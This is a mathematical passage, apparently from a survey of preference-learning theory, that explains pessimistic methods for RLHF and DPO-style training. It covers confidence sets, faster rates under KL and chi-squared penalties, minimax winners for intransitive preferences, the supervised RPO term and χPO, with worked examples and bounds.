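With high probability, the true weights lie in an ellipsoid around $\hat\theta$ that is narrow in directions with plenty of data and wide in the others. The method values each policy by the worst weights in that ellipsoid. The minimum has a closed form:

$$\hat V(\pi)=\hat\theta^\top u_\pi-f\sqrt{u_\pi^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}u_\pi},\qquad u_\pi=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[\phi(y)]-v.$$

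Here $v$ is a baseline feature vector and $\lambda>0$ keeps the matrix invertible. The radius $f$ is proportional to $\sqrt{(d+\log(1/\delta))/(\gamma^2n)+\lambda B^2}$ for $d$ features, failure probability $\delta$ and weights of length at most $B$. The factor $\gamma$ is the smallest slope of the sigmoid over the possible reward gaps. (Zhu and colleagues compute it for gaps up to $LB$, where $L$ bounds the length of a feature vector, but gaps can reach $2LB$, the value they use in a later theorem.)

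The learner returns the policy with the highest $\hat V$. By the same three steps as before, its loss against any comparator $\pi_c$ is at most twice the comparator's penalty, $2f\sqrt{u_{\pi_c}^\top(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}u_{\pi_c}}$.

In the earlier example with short, medium and long responses, the penalty corrects for missing data. Nobody compared the long response, so training left the weight of its rambling feature at zero instead of the true −10, and the model rated that response 4.5 above the medium one. Any ellipsoid that contains the true weights must therefore extend at least 10 units in the rambling direction. With the medium response as the baseline, the long response then has a penalty of at least 10, more than its 4.5 lead, so the learner picks the medium one. The penalty doesn't correct for missing features. If the model lacks the rambling feature, the long response gets the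 same small penalty as the short one, and the learner picks the long response.

The choice of baseline $v$ can change the learned policy because the penalty depends on it. Zhu and colleagues remark that subtracting $v$ does not change the policy, which is true for a fixed reward estimate. But if the baseline were the long response, that response would have no penalty and the medium one would have a penalty of at least 10, so the learner would pick the long response even though nobody compared it. The theorem would still hold, because its bound for the medium response would become equally large. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the most common feature vector in the data as the baseline, which avoids this reversal.

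They also prove that ordinary maximum likelihood can fail no matter how much data it has. In a problem with four responses, the policy that maximizes the fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 for every sample size $n > 1$, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. A simple way to produce such a failure is to let a response's frequency fall like $1/n$, so that it appears in about one comparison at any $n$. If it wins that comparison, maximum likelihood gives it the highest reward the model allows.

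A lower bound shows that no method can improve on order $\Lambda\sqrt{d/n}$ for all problems whose feature coverage is at most $\Lambda$. It matches the upper bound except that the upper bound also includes $1/\gamma$, which grows exponentially with the reward range.

The method also works for rankings of several responses. Developers can fit a model of the whole ranking or, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, split each ranking into pairs. Pessimism gives an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ in both cases. Fitting the whole ranking uses the data more efficiently when there are many rankings.

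### Confidence sets for general rewards

Zhan and colleagues drop the linear model. Their algorithm, FREEHAND, needs only a class of reward functions that contains the true one and a known increasing function, such as the sigmoid, that turns reward gaps into preference probabilities. It has three steps:

1. Fit the maximum-likelihood reward $\hat r$.
2. Keep every reward function in the class whose log-likelihood is within $\zeta$ of the best. Call this set $\mathcal R_{\mathcal D}$.
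3. Return the policy that maximizes the worst-case advantage over a baseline distribution $\mu_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\hat\pi=\arg\max_\pi\ \min_{r\in\mathcal R_{\mathcal D}}\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(y)]\Big).$$

Without the baseline, the minimum could lower every reward by the same constant, which says nothing about the policy.

If $\zeta$ is large enough, $\mathcal R_{\mathcal D}$ contains the true reward with high probability, so the worst case never overstates a policy's true advantage. The loss against a comparator is then at most the gap between the comparator's true and worst-case advantages. Every reward in $\mathcal R_{\mathcal D}$ nearly fits the data, so this gap is small if the data cover the comparator. With Zhan and colleagues' coefficient for reward differences, here written $C_r$, and $\kappa$ for the factor that depends on the reward range,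 the argument gives an error of order

$$C_r\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class. For linear rewards, $\log\mathcal N$ is roughly the number of features, and Zhan and colleagues recover the guarantee of Zhu and colleagues.

The four-response example from Huang and colleagues shows the effect of optimizing for the worst case. Two reward functions fit the data equally well. Both give $a_0$ a reward of 0.5, but one gives $a_1$ a reward of 1 and $a_2$ a reward of 0, while the other reverses these values. FREEHAND keeps both functions, so it rejects always answering $a_1$ and always answering $a_2$, since each policy has a worst-case reward of 0. It can answer $a_0$, or it can split evenly between $a_1$ and $a_2$, which also earns 0.5 under either function. A learner that puts a separate lower bound on each response would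 miss the even split.

### The max-min step on a language model

Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their third step is computationally hard in general. For a neural reward model, $\mathcal R_{\mathcal D}$ is the set of all parameter settings that fit the comparisons almost as well as the best one, and nobody can list this set or describe its shape. Finding the worst reward for a policy means training a reward model against that policy, with new samples from it, and every policy update can change which reward is worst. If this training stops at a reward that is not the worst, the computed value is too high and may no longer be the lower bound that the guarantee requires.

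A more practical version replaces the constraint with a penalty on poor fit:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_r\ \Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\mu_{\text{ref}}}[r(y)]+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(r)\Big),$$

where $\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}$ is the loss for fitting rewards and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the penalty. For neural networks, this problem need not have the same solution as the original. It also remains a contest between two large models. Huang and colleagues argue more broadly that the pessimistic algorithms from reinforcement learning theory need either unrealistic assumptions or changes that void their guarantees before they can run on language models.

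Zhu and colleagues' closed form avoids the inner search but needs fixed features. If these are the 4,096 outputs of a model's last hidden layer, $\Sigma$ has about 17 million entries, which is manageable. If all 7 billion parameters of a model can change, the corresponding matrix has about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. The theoretical radius is also too large to use. With 4,096 features, 60,000 comparisons and reward gaps of up to 4, $f$ is about 15 even without its unspecified constant. A policy with a coverage term of 1 would get a penalty of 15, nearly four times the largest possible gap. Developers who use such penalties therefore have to tune the size of the penalty by experiment.

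Pessimism can also fail when the reward class is very flexible. If a network could assign any rewards to the responses for a new prompt without affecting its fit to the data, all those responses would have the same worst case, and pessimism would give no reason to prefer one over another. Confidence sets are informative about new prompts only when the reward class forces some generalization from the data.

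Zhu and colleagues suggest the KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. But as the four-response example shows, the penalty depends on how probable a response is under the reference policy, not on how uncertain its reward is. Other methods build pessimism into the training loss instead of using confidence sets.

### Faster rates for the KL-regularized objective

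The guarantees so far measure success by true reward alone, and their errors shrink like $1/\sqrt n$. If the score also includes the KL penalty with a fixed weight $\beta$, the error can shrink like $1/n$, so ten times as much data can reduce it tenfold rather than about threefold.

The reason is that the regularized objective is flat near its maximum. The identity from the derivation of the RLHF optimum gives

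$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)=\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

and the KL divergence between two nearby policies grows with the square of their difference. In the original two-response example, with $\beta=0.5$, overestimating the reward gap by 0.1 costs 0.0022 on the objective, and overestimating it by 0.2 costs 0.0083. Doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. Reward errors of order $1/\sqrt n$ therefore lead to losses of order $1/n$, provided the errors are small on the responses that matter.

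*Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits* determines which responses those are. For any reward estimate $r$ and its optimal policy $\pi_r$,

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_r)\ \le\ \frac1\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_\gamma}\Big[\big(r(y)-r^*(y)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\pi_\gamma$ is the optimal policy for some unknown mixture of $r$ and $r^*$. If $r$ overrates a rare response, $\pi_\gamma$ may produce that response often. Earlier proofs of the $1/n$ rate used the fitted reward directly, so they had to assume coverage of every policy that $\pi_\gamma$ might turn out to be.

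Pessimism removes this requirement, so only the optimal policy needs coverage. If $r$ never exceeds $r^*$, the policy for a mixture gives less weight to the responses with the largest errors as the share of $r$ increases. The average squared error is therefore largest when the mixture is entirely $r^*$, so the bound also holds with $\pi^*$ in place of $\pi_\gamma$.

Overrating response C, which nobody had compared in the earlier example, is much more harmful than underrating it. Overrating it by 3 lowers the objective by 1.41, while underrating it by 3 lowers the objective by only 0.002, because the optimal policy hardly ever used it.

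The resulting algorithm subtracts a margin from each fitted reward and puts the result into the closed form $\pi\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, with no max-min search. The difficulty lies in the margin, which must hold for every response at once. For a general reward class it is proportional to $D(y)$, where

$$D^2(y)=\sup_{g,h}\frac{\big(g(y)-h(y)\big)^2}{\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(g(y')-h(y'))^2\big]}.$$

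$D^2$ is the largest disagreement on $y$ between two reward functions, relative to their average disagreement on the data. For neural networks, developers can only approximate it. The main analysis assumes direct, noisy ratings of responses that the reference policy generated. An appendix extends the result to Bradley-Terry comparisons, using a version of $D^2$ for pairs of responses.

Standard proofs for pessimistic methods do not give the faster rate. The KL terms cancel in these proofs, so they bound the loss by the average margin under $\pi^*$, which is of order $1/\sqrt n$. The new proof averages the squared margin instead, which gives the faster rate.

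The upper bound in the 2025 paper uses the average of $D^2$ under $\pi^*$, while its lower bound uses the largest density ratio $C$ of $\pi^*$ to the reference policy. In general, neither quantity bounds the other. In one of the paper's examples, $C$ can be arbitrarily large while $D^2$ stays below a constant, because the features of a rare response are the sum of the features of two common ones.

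Ji and colleagues closed this gap in 2026 for problems in which each response has its own reward. They replaced the general margin with one based on counts, like the one for the 21 responses. With $S$ prompts, $A$ responses to each and rewards between 0 and 1, the error is, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of

$$\frac{SAC}{\beta n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}},$$

and no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The first expression is easy to derive. For a single prompt, the squared margin of a response is of order $1/(n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$, so its average under $\pi^*$ is of order

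$$\frac1n\sum_y\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\le\frac{AC}{n}.$$

The faster rate applies once $n$ exceeds $SAC/\beta^2$. With one prompt, ten responses, $C=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, the threshold is 5,000 ratings. When responses are whole texts, $A$ is so large that the formula is useful only as a guide to how $\beta$, coverage and sample size trade off.

A learner can also reach the $1/n$ rate without pessimism. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, the optimal policy's density ratio to the reference policy never exceeds $e^{1/\beta}$, so the reference policy always covers it to some extent. Ji and colleagues cite a 2025 result for preference data that reaches this rate using only the fitted reward, but its bound includes a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$. Pessimism replaces that factor with the optimal policy's coverage coefficient, which may be much smaller.

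### Other penalties and several steps

Replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty removes coverage from the bound. The 2025 paper proves this for every divergence whose defining function is strongly convex, meaning that its curvature never falls below a fixed positive level. The KL divergence is not strongly convex because its curvature vanishes at large density ratios. With sufficient curvature, a reward error on a response changes the policy only in proportion to that response's reference probability. The loss then depends on the average squared error under the reference policy. Training on the data makes this error small, so neither a change of measure nor pessimism is necessary.

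Poor data can still do harm. The guarantee applies to the penalized objective, and if the reference policy rarely gives good answers, the penalized optimum may be mediocre too. Coverage then limits how good that optimum is rather than how fast the learner approaches it.

The paper's experiments agree with the theory but are small. They include simulated problems with up to 100 options and a task built on the MNIST handwritten digits. On MNIST, the reference policy either chose uniformly among the ten digits or answered 0 at least half the time. The choice of reference made a considerable difference under the KL penalty until the sample was large, but the difference disappeared much sooner under the chi-squared penalty.

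Other work reverses the KL divergence. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability*, study the penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which punishes a policy for neglecting responses that the reference policy gives. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\lambda-r^*(y)},$$

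with $\lambda$ chosen so that the probabilities sum to 1. It moves away from the reference less sharply than the usual optimum. In the two-response example at $\beta=0.1$, the worse response keeps 8% of the probability, compared with 0.02% under the usual penalty.

Full support matters more here because the reversed penalty, unlike the usual one, stays finite when a policy leaves the support of the reference. Moving a small probability $m$ to a response outside the support adds about $\beta m$ to the penalty and can raise expected reward by up to $m$ if rewards lie between 0 and 1. When $\beta<1$, the move improves the objective if the response is good enough, but the data contain no information about whether it is. Zhao and colleagues therefore assume that the reference policy gives every response positive probability, or else restrict the learner to policies inside its support. They do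 not require a minimum probability. Pessimism again gives a $1/n$ rate with coverage of the optimal policy alone, though the dependence on that coverage is worse than in their lower bound.

Hao, Jiang and Qiu (2026), in *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization*, extend the faster rate to decisions over several steps. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state by updating a running average whenever the action appears in the data. Hao and colleagues add the KL penalty at every step and prove a $1/n$ rate both with and without pessimism. The bound without pessimism has a factor of $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}$ for $H$ steps, which is about $6\times10^{47}$ for ten steps at $\beta=1$. Pessimism removes this factor. Jiang and Xie warn against treating everything except the target accuracy as a constant because doing so can hide exponential terms like this one.

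The multi-step analysis also allows the data to come from a policy other than the reference. The optimal policy has the same support as the reference, so the data must then include every action that the reference allows in the states the optimal policy visits. For a language model, this would mean every next token the reference allows after each partial text the optimal policy might produce. The bound also grows with the number of states, which for text is the number of possible partial texts.

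| Penalty in the objective | Pessimism | Error after $n$ samples | Policies the data must cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, general rewards | Yes | $D^2_{\pi^*}\log\mathcal N/(\beta n)$ | The optimum |
| KL, general rewards, preference data | No | $e^{1/\beta}\log\mathcal N/(\beta n)$ | No separate condition |
| Chi-squared, general rewards | No | $\log\mathcal N/(\beta n)$ | None |
| Reversed KL, general rewards | Yes | $C\,D^2_{\pi^*}\log\mathcal N/(\beta n)$ | The optimum |
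| KL, $H$ steps, separate values | Yes | $H^7SAC/(\beta n)$ | The optimum |
| KL, $H$ steps, separate values | No | $e^{H(H+1)/\beta}H^8SAC/(\beta n)$ | The optimum |

The table omits constants and logarithms, and $D^2_{\pi^*}$ is the average of $D^2$ under the optimal policy.

### When preferences are intransitive

All these results assume that each response has a reward. If pooled preferences form cycles, no reward describes them, and "the best policy" needs another definition. A common choice is the minimax winner, the policy with the highest win rate against its toughest opponent. Since two copies of the same policy tie, a minimax winner among all possible policies wins at least half the time against any opponent.

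Huang and colleagues prove that covering a minimax winner is not enough to find one. Their example has four responses. The reference policy gives $a$ and $b$ a probability of $1/C$ each and gives the rest to $c$, so with $C=2$ it never produces $c$. It never produces $d$ for any $C$. Every pair among $a$, $b$ and $c$ is a tie. There are two possibilities for $d$:

| Response | Against $d$, case 1 | Against $d$, case 2 |
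|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Ties | Always loses |
| $b$ | Always loses | Ties |
| $c$ | Always wins | Always loses |

In case 1, always answering $a$ is a minimax winner, because $a$ ties with everything. In case 2, the same is true of $b$. With $C=2$, both policies have a density ratio of only 2. But $d$ never appears in the data, so the data look the same in both cases, and no algorithm can determine which winner to choose.

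Huang and colleagues measure the failure by the duality gap, which here is twice the best opponent's average margin over the policy (the opponent's win rate minus the policy's). They prove that every algorithm has an expected gap of at least 1/8 in one of the cases, however large the dataset. (One threshold in the printed proof should be 1/4 instead of 1/2, but the result stands.) A direct calculation for this example gives a stronger bound of 1/2. The safest policy answers $b$ half the time and $c$ and $d$ a quarter of the time each, and in both cases some opponent beats it 62.5% of the time.

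This could not happen with a Bradley-Terry reward. Ties among $a$, $b$ and $c$ would mean equal rewards, so all three would do equally well against $d$, and any would be a safe choice against the other two. Without a reward, the quality of $a$ depends on its opponents, including those nobody has compared with it, so a lower bound on the comparator's performance requires data about its possible opponents.

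Unilateral concentrability is a sufficient condition. It requires the data to cover every pair made up of one response from the minimax winner $\pi_{\text{MW}}$ and one from any policy in the class:

$$C_{\text{uni}}=\max_{\pi,\,x,\,y,\,y'}\ \frac{\pi(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{MW}}(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)}.$$

Huang and colleagues give an algorithm that achieves the guarantee under this condition without a confidence set. It fits a model of the preference probabilities, then improves a policy over many rounds by rewarding responses that do well against the current version. A chi-squared penalty keeps each version near the reference policy. The duality gap is of order $C_{\text{uni}}$ times a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, plus a similar term that shrinks with the number of unlabeled response pairs. The theorem assumes that the preference model class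 contains the true model and that the policy class contains the ideal update in every round.

If the class includes all policies, $C_{\text{uni}}$ is at least as large as the global coverage coefficient, which is far too large to be useful for text. The same theorem has a weaker requirement that is more plausible for text. The data need to cover only one nearly best opponent of the policy the algorithm returns. Even this requirement fails in the example with $d$, because $d$ is the opponent that shows that the choice is wrong.

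## Pessimism inside the training loss

A learner that searches for the worst plausible reward needs a second large model to supply it. In May 2024 three groups showed that, under certain conditions, a DPO-style loss can solve the same problem without the second model if it includes a supervised term, which rewards the policy for imitating a chosen set of responses. Developers had already tried such terms to keep the probability of preferred responses from falling. Huang and colleagues later proved that the supervised term can fail when the reward class is not convex. They proposed chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), which replaces the logarithm in the DPO loss with another function.

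### From a worst-case reward to a supervised term

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, start from the max-min problem with a penalty for poor fit and add a KL term:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_r\ \Big\{\eta\Big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_b}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)+\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $\pi_b$ is a baseline policy, $\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(r)$ is the average loss of $r$ on the comparisons, and $\eta$ is a weight. The inner minimum picks a reward function that fits the data well and gives $\pi$ the smallest possible improvement over the baseline.

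Suppose the maximum and the minimum can trade places. For a fixed reward, the best policy is the usual RLHF optimum, with value $\beta\log Z_r$, so the problem becomes

$$\min_r\ \Big\{\eta\Big(\beta\log Z_r-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_b}[r(y)]\Big)+\mathcal L_{\mathcal D}(r)\Big\}.$$

The inner bracket is the improvement over the baseline that a policy could achieve if $r$ were true. When two reward functions fit the comparisons equally well, the loss is lower for the one that promises less, and this is where the pessimism comes from. Substituting $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$, as in DPO, turns the bracket into a supervised loss, up to a constant:

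$$\min_\pi\ \Big\{\eta\beta\,\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_b}\big[-\log\pi(y)\big]+L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi)\Big\}.$$

If $\pi_b$ is the distribution of preferred responses in the dataset, training needs no new samples, whereas HyPO has to sample from the current policy. Liu and colleagues point out that changing $\beta$ in DPO only rescales the gradient from each comparison, while the supervised term also changes the gradient's direction.

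*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei et al., 2024) reaches the same kind of loss by penalizing reward functions whose optimal policy has a high value. It fixes the undetermined constant by making rewards average zero under a calibration policy, which corresponds to $\pi_b$. The extra term is then proportional to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_b\,\|\,\pi)$. Reversing its sign makes the learner optimistic, which encourages exploration when the learner can collect new comparisons. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein et al., 2024) interprets DPO with a similar KL term as optimization against the worst of all reward models that nearly minimize the DPO loss. Some of these reward models have finite rewards even when labelers never disagree, so the method can avoid DPO's drift toward infinite reward gaps.

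The supervised term has a simple effect on uncompared responses if each response has its own reward. The derivative of $\beta\log Z_r$ with respect to $r(y)$ is $\pi(y)$, and the comparisons contribute nothing for an uncompared $y$, so at the minimum

$$\pi(y)=\pi_b(y).$$

In the earlier example with response C, which no labeler had seen, a wrongly extrapolated reward made the policy answer C 64% of the time. C would keep its original probability of 1% if the baseline were the reference policy, and would fall to zero if the baseline were the preferred responses. The supervised term also corrects the example with the rambling long response, provided the model has a feature for rambling. DPO gave that response 98.9% of the probability, and the supervised term would lower it to one third or zero, depending on the baseline. The equality may not hold for a neural network, which cannot adjust each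 reward separately.

### The guarantee and its convexity condition

Let $J_0(\pi)=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r^*(y)]$ be the average true reward without any penalty. For the max-min problem, Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to a constant factor,

$$J_0(\pi_c)-J_0(\hat\pi)\lesssim\frac{(1+e^R)^2\,(C_r^2+1)\sqrt{\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_c\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sqrt n}.$$

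The theorem requires Bradley-Terry preferences, a reward class that contains the true reward, and rewards between 0 and $R$. $\mathcal N$ measures the size of the reward class, and $C_r$ is Zhan and colleagues' coefficient for reward differences, with $\pi_b$ as the baseline. The data need to cover only the comparator and may come from a policy other than the reference. The coefficient appears squared because the theorem's choice of $\eta$ does not depend on $C_r$. If $C_r$ were known, $\eta$ could be chosen to give a bound proportional to $C_r$. The theorem also sets $\beta=1/\sqrt n$, which is only about 0.004 for 60,000 comparisons.

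Developers minimize the simpler loss, so they also need the exchange of maximum and minimum to be valid. Liu and colleagues prove that it is if the reward class is compact and the objective is "convex-like". Convex-like means that for any two reward functions in the class and any weighted average of their objectives, a single function in the class does at least as well as that average for every policy. Linear rewards with bounded weights satisfy this condition because averaging two of them gives another such reward. Networks of a fixed size generally do not, because representing the average of two networks' outputs may require a larger network.

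Huang and colleagues show how the supervised term can fail, using a version of their four-response example. The reward class contains only the two functions that differ on whether $a_1$ or $a_2$ is the best response. If neither response appears in the data, the two functions have the same DPO loss. They also have the same supervised loss, because the reference policy treats $a_1$ and $a_2$ alike. The supervised term therefore cannot favor the correct function at any weight, and at $\beta=0.05$ the learner may still answer the worthless $a_2$ nearly every time.

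Adding the average of the two functions to the class would solve the problem. The average gives $a_0$, $a_1$ and $a_2$ a reward of 0.5 each and fits the data just as well. Its predicted improvement over the reference policy is only 0.21, compared with 0.37 for either original function, so the supervised term selects it. The resulting policy answers with $a_0$ 99.8% of the time.

A larger $\beta$ would help with this prompt, so Huang and colleagues add a second prompt on which a large $\beta$ makes the policy too conservative. With $n$ comparisons and probability at least 6%, the average loss relative to always answering $a_0$ is at least 1/16 for $\beta\le1/(2\log n)$ and at least a constant divided by $\log n$ for larger $\beta$. Halving the second bound requires squaring the number of comparisons. The max-min problem itself avoids this difficulty here because its solution must do well under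 both reward functions.

This counterexample disproves a general guarantee, but it only weakly predicts how neural networks behave, because it uses a class of two functions and assumes that the learner breaks the tie in the worst way. Although a large network's reward class is not convex, it contains many functions close to the average. Whether training finds one of them is an empirical question.

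### What the supervised term has achieved

In 2024, Liu and colleagues compared RPO with DPO on two models with about 7 billion parameters, using the preferred responses as the baseline and $\eta=0.005$. One model started from Mistral and trained on UltraFeedback, and the other started from Gemma and trained on a smaller mixture of datasets. In both, the preferred responses kept a notably higher probability under RPO than under DPO.

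| Model | Method | Wins against the other method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | DPO | 44.0% | 21.15% | 7.278 |
| Mistral | RPO | 56.0% | 23.28% | 7.381 |
| Gemma | DPO | 46.0% | 15.36% | 7.688 |
| Gemma | RPO | 54.0% | 15.51% | 7.916 |

All the differences favor RPO, but they are small. The direct comparisons used 150 examples each, which gives a standard error of about 4 percentage points. An officially released DPO model of the Mistral series scored 13.20% on AlpacaEval 2. Two DPO runs with similar recipes therefore differed by nearly 8 points, almost four times the gap between DPO and RPO.

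The results described earlier from Razin and colleagues and *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* also suggest that the term keeps preferred responses from losing probability. None of this evidence isolates the effect of pessimism, because imitating good responses could improve a model even if the learned rewards had no errors.

### Why KL is too weak a penalty

From here on, the reference policy also generates the data. The change of measure bounds the error in a policy's estimated reward by $\epsilon\sqrt{C^\pi}$, where $C^\pi$ is the policy's average density ratio to the reference policy. A penalty makes the estimate pessimistic only if it grows at least as fast as this bound when the policy moves away from the data. The KL divergence is at most $\log C^\pi$, so it grows too slowly. The chi-squared divergence equals $(C^\pi-1)/2$, so it eventually outgrows any multiple of $\sqrt{C^\pi}$.

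In the four-response example, suppose the learner has the wrong reward function, which overrates $a_2$ by 1. At $\beta=0.05$ the two penalties are:

| Policy | Overestimate of its reward | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a_0$ | 0 | 0.035 | 0.025 |
| Always $a_2$ | 1 | 0.38 | 50 |

The KL penalty for always answering $a_2$ is smaller than the overestimate, so the learner still prefers $a_2$. The chi-squared penalty rules out $a_2$, yet for the well-covered $a_0$ it is slightly lower than the KL penalty. Under KL, a $\beta$ large enough to rule out $a_2$ brings back the worthless $a_3$, as shown earlier.

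### The link function

DPO depends on the formula that expresses a reward through its optimal policy. A similar formula exists for other penalties. Let the penalty be

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[f\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)\right]$$

for a convex function $f$. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot improve the penalized reward. Every response with positive probability therefore satisfies

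$$r(y)=\beta f'\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)+\text{constant}.$$

The function $f'$ is called the link. For KL, $f(z)=z\log z$, and the link is $\log z$ plus a constant, as in DPO. For chi-squared, $f(z)=\frac12(z-1)^2$, and the link is $z$ minus a constant, so the implicit reward would be $\beta$ times the density ratio itself.

Under the pure chi-squared penalty, the optimal policy can give a response zero probability even when the reference policy does not, and the formula then fails for that response. In the original two-response example, where A has a reference probability of 0.2, the chi-squared optimum at $\beta=0.1$ always answers A, so the density ratios are 5 for A and 0 for the other response. The implicit reward gap is $0.1\times(5-0)=0.5$, although the true gap is 1. Any gap of 0.5 or more leads to the same policy, so the true gap cannot be recovered from the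 policy.

Huang and colleagues solve this by adding the KL penalty back. The function for the mixed penalty is $f(z)=\frac12(z-1)^2+z\log z$, and its derivative is

$$\phi(z)=z+\log z.$$

As $z$ approaches zero, $\phi(z)$ goes to minus infinity, so every finite reward gives a positive probability. In the example, B now keeps 2.3% of the probability, and the implicit rewards differ by exactly 1. The KL part makes this encoding possible, while the chi-squared part provides the pessimism. The link $z+\gamma\log z$ has nearly the same guarantee for any $0<\gamma\le 1$.

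Putting the link into the reward-fitting loss gives χPO:

$$-\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in\mathcal D}\log\sigma\left(\mathrm{clip}_{2R}\left[\beta\phi\left(\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\right)-\beta\phi\left(\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]\right),$$

where $\mathrm{clip}_{2R}$ limits the gap to the range from $-2R$ to $2R$.

### How far the policy can move

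The new link sharply limits density ratios. When rewards lie between 0 and $R$, averaging the optimality formula over the reference policy shows that its constant is at least $-\beta$. Therefore $\phi(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})\le1+R/\beta$, and since $\phi(z)\ge z$ for $z\ge1$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\le1+\frac R\beta.$$

Under KL, the limit is $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the reward range. With $R=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the KL limit is about 22,000 and the other limit is 11. Solving $z+\log z=11$ exactly lowers the limit of 11 to 8.8.

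This caution also limits how much training can raise the probability of a good response that is rare under the reference policy. Suppose a response has reference probability 0.1% and reward 1, and all others have reward 0. At $\beta=0.1$, the KL optimum produces it 96% of the time, while the mixed optimum produces it less than 1% of the time, even if the reward is correct. For a response of 200 tokens, raising its probability to 8.8 times the reference value means raising each token's probability by only about 1% on average. A ratio of at most 8.8 also keeps the KL divergence below 2.2 nats, whereas the DPO summarizers of Song and colleagues ended 45 to 69 nats from their reference policies.

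The limit is less severe for a policy that selects among the reference policy's own responses. For example, a policy that samples only from the best tenth has a density ratio of 10, regardless of response length. Competing with such a policy is a meaningful goal, but the reference policy must already produce good responses fairly often.

### The theorem for χPO

Huang and colleagues prove their guarantee under these assumptions:

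- Preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, with true rewards between 0 and $R$, where $R\ge1$.
- Both responses in every pair are independent draws from the reference policy.
- The policy class $\Pi$ contains the optimal policy for the true reward under the mixed penalty at the chosen $\beta$.
- For every policy in the class and every two responses to a prompt, the implicit rewards $\beta\phi(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ differ by at most $V$, where $V\ge R$.
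- The class is finite, though standard arguments extend the result to infinite classes, and training finds the policy in it with the lowest loss.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every comparator $\pi_c$ then satisfies

$$J_0(\pi_c)-J_0(\hat\pi)\lesssim Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi_c}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}+\beta\,C^{\pi_c}+\frac{V^2e^{4R}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{\beta n}.$$

The bound depends on the comparator's coverage but not on the learned policy's, and it does not require the class to be convex. With the best $\beta$ for a given comparator, the last two terms are at most of the same order as the first, so the error is proportional to $\sqrt{C^{\pi_c}/n}$.

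That choice of $\beta$ depends on the comparator's coverage, which a developer normally does not know. Setting $\beta$ without knowing the coverage still gives a guarantee for every comparator at once, but with $C^{\pi_c}$ in place of its square root. Huang and colleagues also prove that when bounded rewards define the policy class, a single $\beta$ achieves the better rate for all comparators, but they know of no way to find that $\beta$ from data.

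The constants are too large for the theorem to set $\beta$ in practice. With $R=1$, $V=2$, $C^{\pi_c}=2$, a class of only 1,000 policies and the constants from the appendix, the bound at 95% confidence falls below 1, the whole reward range, only after about 20 million comparisons. For the roughly 93,000 comparisons in the TL;DR training data, the prescribed $\beta$ is about 5, 100 times the 0.05 that developers commonly use there. At $\beta=5$, no density ratio could exceed 1.2.

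### How the penalty cancels the error

The proof treats the learned policy $\hat\pi$ as if it came from RLHF. Let $\hat r=\beta\phi(\hat\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be its implicit reward. Maximum likelihood makes reward differences under $\hat r$ match the true reward differences with root-mean-square error $\epsilon$ over pairs from the reference policy. The learned policy also satisfies the optimality formula for $\hat r$ by construction, so it is the best of all policies for that reward under the mixed penalty.

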